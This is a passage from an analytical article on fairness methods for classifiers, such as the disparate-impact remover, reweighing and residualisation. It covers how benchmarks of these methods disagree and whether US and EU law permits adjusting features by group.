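Averaged across all eight methods, the demographic parity gap was 8.8 percentage points smaller than with no fairness method, and the difference in true-positive rates was 11.9 points smaller. The disparate-impact remover seems to have contributed very little to these reductions. Its results were "largely indistinguishable" from those of models trained on the private data with no fairness method, and in some cases both accuracy and disparity were slightly worse than for ordinary models trained on the real data. Reweighing consistently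 reduced the parity gap with a moderate loss of accuracy, but had less effect on the difference in true-positive rates. The paper shows each method's results only in charts, so the size of reweighing's advantage is uncertain.

Two post-processing methods did best. Reject option classification changes decisions near the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group. Equalised odds post-processing changes some decisions at random to bring the groups' error rates together. The better of the two beat the best pre-processing method in 73% of comparisons on a score that combined accuracy with disparity.

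*Where to Intervene?* attributes the remover's failure to unmet assumptions about how the data were prepared, but does not name them. Its appendix suggests what they might be. The researchers dropped four columns from Adult, including capital gains and the numerical version of education. Of the ten features left, only age and working hours were originally numeric, and the researchers grouped both into bands, which were 20 hours wide for working hours. The remover cannot separate people who share a value, so wide bands limit the adjustments it can make.

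The other features were categories, which the software replaced with whole numbers. The remover needs values with a meaningful order, and these numbers often have none. For example, COMPAS includes a risk rating of low, medium or high. The software normally numbers categories alphabetically, so high would be 0, low 1 and medium 2. This would put low risk between high and medium, making a defendant's rank on this feature meaningless. The benchmark is therefore good evidence against using the remover on data prepared this way, but weak evidence about how it performs on suitable data.

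### A score that the remover cannot change

Oldfield and colleagues built FairPrep, a benchmark for pre-processing methods. Before training any model, it calculates the ratio of the groups' favourable-outcome rates in the data. The table gives this ratio for the original data and after each of three methods. The third, learned fair representations, replaces each record with a new one designed to hide group membership, and here it also replaces the labels.

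| Data set | Original | Disparate-impact remover | Reweighing | Learned fair representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.360 | 0.360 | 1.000 | 0.601 |
| COMPAS | 0.788 | 0.788 | 1.000 | 0.786 |
| German Credit | 0.897 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1 |

The ratio depends only on the labels and the weights. The remover changes neither, so the figure for Adult would still be 0.360 if it had replaced every feature with random numbers. Reweighing gets 1.000 because its formula sets the weighted base rates equal, whatever the features contain. Neither result predicts what a trained model will do. In the skills test, reweighing gives the data set a ratio of 1, but the trained model has a ratio of 0.79.

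The last column shows how little a perfect score can mean. On German Credit, learned fair representations labelled all 1,000 borrowers as good risks. (The original ratio of 0.897 also differs from the 0.79 for age, so the protected attribute was probably sex, which this data set does not reliably record.)

Oldfield and colleagues conclude that the remover's "rank-preserving transformations alone are insufficient for correcting entrenched disparities". This ratio is not evidence for that, though it may be true. The "consistency" figure in the same results is more informative. It measures how often people with similar features have the same label, so it does depend on the features, yet the remover left it unchanged to three decimal places on all three data sets. Either the repair hardly altered the features, perhaps because most were yes/no columns, or the software calculated consistency from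 the original features.

The paper gives results for trained models only with reweighing, using logistic regression on Adult at cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.99. Most disparities moved closer to zero across the range, and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes) stayed about the same. Because it gives no such results for the remover, the paper does not establish which method produces fairer decisions.

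### Benchmarks that train models with the remover

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested the remover and six other methods with logistic regression. They made 136 tasks from 44 data sets by varying the protected attribute. They ran each method, and an unadjusted model for comparison, on five random splits of each task, for a total of 5,440 models. The collection is less varied than it sounds, because ten data sets come from the American Community Survey and four are versions of German Credit.

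Many of the changes in accuracy or disparity were no larger than 0.01. No method was consistently best, and rankings varied considerably across tasks. Simson and colleagues then tried to predict each method's effect on true-positive rates from properties of the data. One influential property for all seven methods was how well the other features revealed the protected attribute. This makes sense for the remover, which has little to repair when the data contain no strong proxies.

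The most detailed evidence on the remover comes from an older paper, *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, in which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared 17 methods on eight tasks from five data sets. They trained logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four neural networks, each on 50 random splits. Across all methods, disparities fell significantly in 46% of cases and accuracy fell significantly in 66%. The remover was one of only seven methods that significantly reduced disparities in more than half of the cases.

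To judge whether a reduction in disparity justified the loss of accuracy, Chen and colleagues compared each method with a deliberately crude baseline. The baseline replaces a random share of an ordinary model's predictions with the more common outcome, which narrows the gap between groups but lowers accuracy. A method has a good trade-off if it beats this baseline, and a "win-win" result if it improves both accuracy and fairness.

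Reweighing had a good or win-win result in 77% of runs, more than any other method. But the remover came first among all 17 methods in 27% of comparisons, compared with 13% for reweighing. Only Fairway, which deletes ambiguous training examples and then tunes the model for both accuracy and fairness, came first more often (30%). The next table shows how often the remover and reweighing came first on each task. Methods could share first place.

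| Task (protected attribute) | Remover best | Reweighing best |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 11% | 0% |
| Adult (race) | 46% | 7% |
| COMPAS (sex) | 50% | 4% |
| COMPAS (race) | 34% | 13% |
| German Credit (sex) | 32% | 0% |
| German Credit (age) | 34% | 28% |
| Bank marketing (age) | 0% | 43% |
| Use of medical care (race) | 14% | 9% |

The remover did well on the court and credit data but never came first on bank marketing, where the task is to predict who will take out a term deposit. Reweighing was reliable, though not often the best. By average rank among the 17 methods, the remover was 3rd for accuracy and 8th for the demographic parity gap, while reweighing was 4th and 5th. So the remover kept slightly more accuracy, and reweighing did more to equalise selection rates.

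These results are hard to explain if the remover does nothing. Chen and colleagues used AIF360's ready-made data sets, which may have contained more numerical features for the remover to repair than the 2026 benchmark's data did. They also trained on real records, without noise added to protect privacy.

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2019), three of whom had helped to invent the remover, published one of the first comparisons of this kind. According to *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024), it covered one pre-processing method, three in-training methods and seven fairness measures. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) summarises the 2019 comparison as finding that the methods were sensitive to how researchers split the data into training and test sets. *FairPrep* (2019), which presents a different tool from the other FairPrep, reran some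 of the same data sets and methods. It found that data cleaning and stricter evaluation also affected how well the methods appeared to work.

### Why the results disagree

Benchmarks that name the same data set often use different data. These are the numbers of records in four of them:

| Benchmark | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| *Where to Intervene?* | 47,621 | 5,050 |
| Oldfield and colleagues | 48,842 | 5,278 |
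| Simson and colleagues | 32,560 | 6,172 |
| Chen and colleagues | 45,222 | 6,167 |

How a study handles categorical features probably affects the remover's results more than the number of records does. Feldman and colleagues deleted unordered categories, *Where to Intervene?* turned them into whole numbers, and Simson and colleagues turned them into yes/no columns. The repair hardly changes the link between yes/no columns and the protected attribute, so a benchmark with many such columns will show a small effect even if the remover works well on incomes and ages.

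A second choice is whether the model can see the protected attribute. Defrance and colleagues make this an explicit setting in their benchmark, because methods and software differ on it. It can decide the result. In the earlier example of the employer who predicts ratings from experience, residualising experience closes a gap of 13 points. If the employer then leaves group membership in the table, least squares fits

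y = 2 × (adjusted experience) + 13s + constant

and the whole gap returns. The disparate-impact remover would fail in the same way here if the two groups' experience differed only by a shift. Anyone who finds that either method has no effect should first check that the protected attribute is no longer among the model's inputs.

The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. If Chen and colleagues' crude alternative turns a random half of a model's decisions into rejections, it halves the demographic parity gap but leaves the selection-rate ratio unchanged. They report gaps but not ratios, so we can't tell from their results whether a model would pass the 80% rule.

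Even measures with the same name can differ. The "equalised odds difference" in *Bias Begins with Data* compares only true-positive rates, so a method could score perfectly on it while making false-positive rates very unequal. *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, which does test linear residualisation, uses absolute values, so a method that reverses a disparity gets the same score as one that leaves it unchanged.

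None of these four benchmarks measures profit on credit data, and accuracy can be a poor guide to it. The two models discussed earlier each classify 730 of the 1,000 German loans correctly, but one approves 660 good loans and 230 bad ones, while the other approves 560 good loans and 130 bad ones. If a good loan earns $1,000 and a bad one loses $2,000, the first model makes $200,000 and the second makes $300,000. A fairness method that moved a lender from the first model to the second would not change accuracy, but it would raise profit by $100,000 and reject 100 more people who would have repaid.

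Chance accounts for some of the disagreement. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of in-training methods, warns that minor differences in data preparation and splitting can change performance significantly. For example, a test set of 30% of the German Credit records, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, contains only about 60 borrowers aged 25 or under. Approving three more of them would raise the group's approval rate by about five percentage points, far more than the 0.01 that Simson and colleagues treat as the threshold for a sizable change.

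Methods also differ in the group data they require. A lender can use reweighing without asking new applicants for their race, but the remover and linear residualisation need that information for every decision. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023) questions whether comparisons across types of method are consistent in the group data they allow, and recommends that benchmarks account for the group data each method needs. A small gain in accuracy may not justify collecting sensitive information from every applicant.

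Most benchmarks measure accuracy against labels that may themselves be biased. Defrance and colleagues include one data set that partly avoids this problem. For each of 856 pupils, it has both a human prediction of how the pupil would do at school and the actual result. A model can be trained on the predictions, which are probably more biased, and tested on the results. If a fairness method lowers agreement with the predictions but raises agreement with the results, it has improved the model. Such data sets are rare and usually small, so Defrance and colleagues also use the five American Community Survey tasks.

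### Past records and deployed systems

Researchers made all of these comparisons on existing or artificial records, and no employer, lender or court acted on the predictions. Chen and colleagues wanted to test deployed systems but could not, because organisations rarely release the code or data behind them, for privacy and legal reasons. They instead chose common types of model, citing a UK government review which found that most banks used logistic regression or random forests for credit scoring.

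A bank's choice between those two models could matter a great deal for linear residualisation, because a random forest can leak much more protected-attribute information. Before relying on an adjusted model, a bank could run it alongside its existing one and compare their decisions. The comparison would show changes in approval rates, but not whether the newly approved applicants repay.

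## Whether the law permits adjusting features by group

A bank or employer must check whether the adjustment is legal before acting on an adjusted model. Both procedures normally give two people with the same raw score different adjusted scores because they belong to different groups. In the test-score example, quantile repair turns both a woman's 750 and a man's 500 into 625. An employer who then sets a pass mark of 625 in effect requires a raw score of 750 from women and 500 from men.

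With linear residualisation, a single cut-off for the adjusted scores also amounts to a separate cut-off for each group, because a linear model's score on the residuals equals its score on the original features minus an amount that depends only on the person's group. Suppose the employer who predicts ratings from experience decides to interview everyone with a predicted rating of at least 20.5. After residualisation, members of one group need 11 years of experience and members of the other need 7. US law may treat this as disparate treatment, even if the employer only wanted to reduce disparate impact.

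Feldman and colleagues came close to this problem in their example of Alice and her secret hiring algorithm. They assume that the law forbids Alice to use the protected attribute in her decisions, but she cannot repair a new applicant's features without it. Their abstract also describes the method as similar to real selection practices "that have recently received legal scrutiny".

### The ban on adjusting test scores

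The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned the most direct form of adjustment. Under *§ 2000e–2* of the U.S. Code, an employer may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-off scores or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies to hiring and promotion, and it protects every group, not only disadvantaged ones. Repairing aptitude-test scores by race would plainly violate the ban.

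The practice that led to the ban closely resembled the disparate-impact remover. In the 1980s the US Labor Department promoted a system that reported job-seekers' aptitude scores as percentiles within their own racial group, which is also the remover's first step. The Justice Department objected, and *Issues in Equity and Law* discusses how the two agencies reached such different conclusions.

The ban does not cover loans, and its list of characteristics leaves out age. It is also unclear whether years of experience, or a score from software that screens CVs, counts as a "test". But a broader provision of the same section makes an employment practice unlawful if race or sex was "a motivating factor", even when other factors played a part. Subtracting women's average years of experience from each woman's total makes sex an explicit factor. Business necessity, the employer's usual defence against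 a claim of disparate impact, is no defence against a claim of intentional discrimination.

Physical tests are a partial exception. Columbia Law Review's *Title VII* describes how employers, especially police forces, set different raw cut-offs for men and women so that similar shares of each pass. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that such standards are lawful if they reflect physiological differences and are equally demanding for both sexes. That reasoning would be hard to extend to race, or to features such as income, where people disagree about why the groups differ.

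### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

The firefighter data that Feldman and colleagues repaired come from the leading case on the conflict between disparate treatment and disparate impact. No Black candidate scored high enough in the exams for immediate promotion. The city of New Haven threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Firefighters who had expected promotion, nearly all of them white, then sued for disparate treatment.

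The Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four in 2009. It held that an employer may take such a step only with "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A racial gap in the results was not enough, because the city could have defended an exam that was related to the job. The Court also reasoned that, since the 1991 ban stops an employer from rescoring a test by race, the employer may not take the larger step of discarding the test for racial reasons.

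A low selection-rate ratio alone therefore does not entitle an employer to adjust scores. However, the Court distinguished designing a test from changing it after people have taken it. Before giving a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to candidates of all races.

### Changing the training data instead

That distinction supports the best legal argument for some pre-processing methods. Training records describe past cases, so changing them alters nobody's test result. If the finished model then scores every new applicant with one formula that doesn't use group membership, the designer can argue that the protected attribute only influenced the design of the test. Reweighing, LEACE, Pope and Sydnor's method, and residualising only the training data all fit this description. Ordinary residualisation and the disparate-impact remover do not, because they change each new applicant's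 features according to group.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, agree that using the attribute only in training fits well with *Ricci*, but they doubt that it avoids unequal treatment. If the other features reveal everyone's sex, a flexible model can apply different rules to men and women even without sex as an input. They argue that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses sex openly.

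When the features reveal sex only partly, the model may favour people who resemble the disadvantaged group. In one experiment with invented hiring data, men averaged 11 years of experience, women averaged 5 and had longer hair, and past hiring depended only on experience. The researchers trained a linear classifier under a constraint meant to equalise hiring rates, without giving it the applicant's sex when it made decisions. It nearly equalised the rates by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost their places because their hair was short, and some long-haired men with less experience gained places.

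A linear model can hardly avoid this. In the simulated data, average hair length is 17.5 units for women and about 7.8 for men. For a linear score based only on experience and hair length to have the same mean for both sexes, each unit of hair length must add the same amount to the score as 0.62 years of experience. LEACE would produce such a score.

Pope and Sydnor's method includes sex in the regression, so hair length, which has no effect of its own on hiring, gets a weight of about zero. The experience gap remains, and so does most of the difference in hiring rates. The objection therefore applies to methods that force parity on a model that isn't given anyone's group, and much less to methods that only stop features from acting as proxies.

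*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds a concern about incentives, with graduate admissions in computer science as the example. A model forced into parity this way may favour applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in machine learning. It would then penalise women for entering male-dominated subfields, which could entrench the pattern the intervention was meant to correct.

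### Does reducing disparity require treating groups differently?

Lipton and colleagues show that unequal treatment is the most accurate way to get equal selection rates, though not the only way. Suppose an employer must select 40% of each group. Selecting someone with probability p of being a good worker, instead of rejecting them, changes expected accuracy in proportion to 2p − 1. The most accurate choice is therefore the 40% of each group with the highest p, which normally means a different cut-off for each group. A rule that ignores group membership either selects the same people or replaces some with people who have a lower p.

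Separate cut-offs also keep candidates in the same order within each group, and a designer can set them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place.

They tested this on about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so they created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. A model trained on these records had a selection-rate ratio of 0.71. The training-only constraint raised the ratio to at most 0.78, and five of the 43 applicants it newly rejected were women, the group it was supposed to help. Separate cut-offs for men and women raised the ratio to almost 1, and accuracy was less than one percentage point below the constrained model's.

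The next table gives their results on public data. The ratio compares the groups' rates of positive predictions, and the separate cut-offs are set to match the accuracy of the training-only method.

| Data set (attribute) | Ratio, ordinary model | Ratio, training-only | Ratio, separate cut-offs | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, training-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 85% | 85% |
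| Bank marketing (marital status) | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 89% | 89% |
| Credit default (sex) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 82% | 74% |
| Employee attrition (marital status) | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 87% | 86% |
| Customer attrition (marital status) | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 80% | 79% |

These experiments tested a single training-only method, which relies on an approximation, so its poor results on Adult and credit default may not be typical. The theorem covers every training-only method, but it assumes that the employer knows each person's true probability.

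The theorem is of little practical use for employment tests in the United States, because the most accurate way to equalise selection rates is to use different cut-off scores for different groups, which the 1991 Act explicitly forbids.

### US policy since April 2025

Recent changes in US policy have weakened the legal pressure to reduce disparities but have not made it legally easier to adjust features by group. Executive Order 14281, dated April 23, 2025 according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations for recipients of federal funds.

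An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so employers are still liable under the U.S. Code for an unjustified disparate impact, and workers can still sue. A worker can also win by identifying an alternative practice that the employer refused to adopt. An equally accurate model with a smaller disparity might qualify, but presumably not if it depended on rescoring tests by race.

Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) rules for lenders under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a final rule of April 22, 2026, removes that test on the ground that the Act does not authorise it. The rule takes effect on July 21, 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact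 claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court recognised such claims in 2015.

The same rule permits little use of either adjustment method. A credit-scoring system may use age as a variable, as long as being elderly never counts against an applicant, but it may not use any other protected characteristic. Residualising on race or sex would put a forbidden variable into the calculation. Residualising income on age might be acceptable, because income tends to fall in retirement and the adjustment would help older applicants. Residualising length of credit history on age would probably count against them.

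Training-only methods carry some risk too. The official commentary prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies if the lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by protected characteristic. This prohibition might cover a lender whose model rewarded a trait that, like long hair, is more common among women, to approve more of them. A lender that used Pope and Sydnor's method to stop features from acting as proxies would have a better defence. The rule also bars commercial lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility for special purpose credit programmes, which had been an open way to direct credit to underserved groups.

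A court may overturn the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a lawsuit against it on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this is the second such challenge. If the plaintiffs win, lenders will again have to justify practices that have a disparate impact, but a win would not permit them to score applicants differently by race.

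### The European rule on sensitive data

European law approaches the question through data protection. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most tools for recruitment and for scoring people's credit. The provider must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once the bias has been corrected.

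These conditions suit methods that need the attribute only during training. Linear residualisation and the disparate-impact remover need it for every applicant while the system is in use, and the lender or employer usually has to process it, not the provider that built the system. The article applies to special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. These don't include sex or age, so a firm adjusting for either doesn't need this exception, though ordinary data-protection rules still apply. Equality law, rather than this article, determines whether two applicants with the same features may receive different scores.

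In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a broader permission, which would also cover systems that are not high-risk and organisations that use AI systems. A firm planning to rely on the exception should therefore check the current consolidated text of the Act.

### When nobody has recorded the attribute

Many organisations could not use either method even if the law allowed it, because they don't know their applicants' groups. US lenders, for instance, generally may not ask about race, with exceptions such as mortgages. Lin and Booth designed their method for this situation. It residualises the features on an estimate of the attribute.

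The method starts with a few features that are expected to differ between groups, and treats each hidden group as having its own distribution of those features. It begins with a guess about these distributions and calculates each person's probability of belonging to each group. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the distributions, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise. After residualisation, the final model for yes/no outcomes is a logistic regression with a penalty for any association between its predictions and the estimated groups.

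The algorithm is never given anyone's true group, so it may divide the population differently. On Adult, Lin and Booth estimated sex from age, marital status and relationship status. The resulting clusters could easily reflect marriage more than sex. On COMPAS, they estimated race partly from the commercial tool's risk score, so the clusters may separate high-risk from low-risk defendants.

Some data cannot support an estimate. A single yes/no feature provides only one proportion, which is not enough to work out the sizes of two groups and the share of each that answers yes. A single bell-shaped feature can sort 95% of people correctly into two equally large groups only if the group means are at least about 3.3 standard deviations apart.

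| Data set (attribute) | AUROC, estimated attribute | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, adjusted | Gap, ordinary model | Gap, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 0.70 | 85.6% | 83.7% | 0.089 | 0.058 |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.62 | 68.1% | 67.8% | 0.171 | 0.132 |

On a third data set, of heart-rhythm disorders, the AUROC for sex was only 0.57. In Lin and Booth's table for Adult, the gap fell by about a third and accuracy fell by almost two percentage points, although they describe the result as a gap "near zero" for a loss of about 1% in accuracy. The adjusted model's gap is measured between the estimated groups, so it may understate the gap between actual men and women.

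The earlier formula for wrongly recorded groups has a more general form, which shows how much a poor estimate leaves behind. Let a feature's mean differ by δ between the true groups s, and let the errors in the estimate ŝ be unrelated to the feature within each group. The regression on ŝ has a slope of δ · Cov(s, ŝ)/Var(ŝ), and the true groups' average estimates differ by Cov(s, ŝ)/Var(s). The adjustment removes the product of the two, which is ρ²δ, where ρ is the correlation between the estimated and true attributes. The remaining gap is

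(1 − ρ²)δ

If the estimates are bell-shaped and the groups are the same size, an AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.35, so 88% of the gap remains. In the test-score example, that would be 132 of the 150 points. At an AUROC of 0.62, about 96% remains.

The formula doesn't apply to features used to produce the estimate, because errors in the estimate then depend on those features. If the clusters on Adult mainly reflect marriage, the adjustment will remove differences between married and unmarried people, including among women, but leave much of the gap between the sexes.

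An organisation without data on the true attribute cannot detect this failure. One of Lin and Booth's criteria for choosing among estimates even favours those whose groups have similar average outcomes, so randomly assigned groups would score well on it. The organisation could check its estimates directly with a small survey in which applicants volunteer their race or sex.

Estimating the attribute probably doesn't avoid the legal problem either. A lender that estimates race to adjust scores by race is still trying to treat applicants according to race, and also risks assigning them to the wrong group. A man whose records resemble those of most women would receive the women's adjustment, like the long-haired men in Lipton and colleagues' example.
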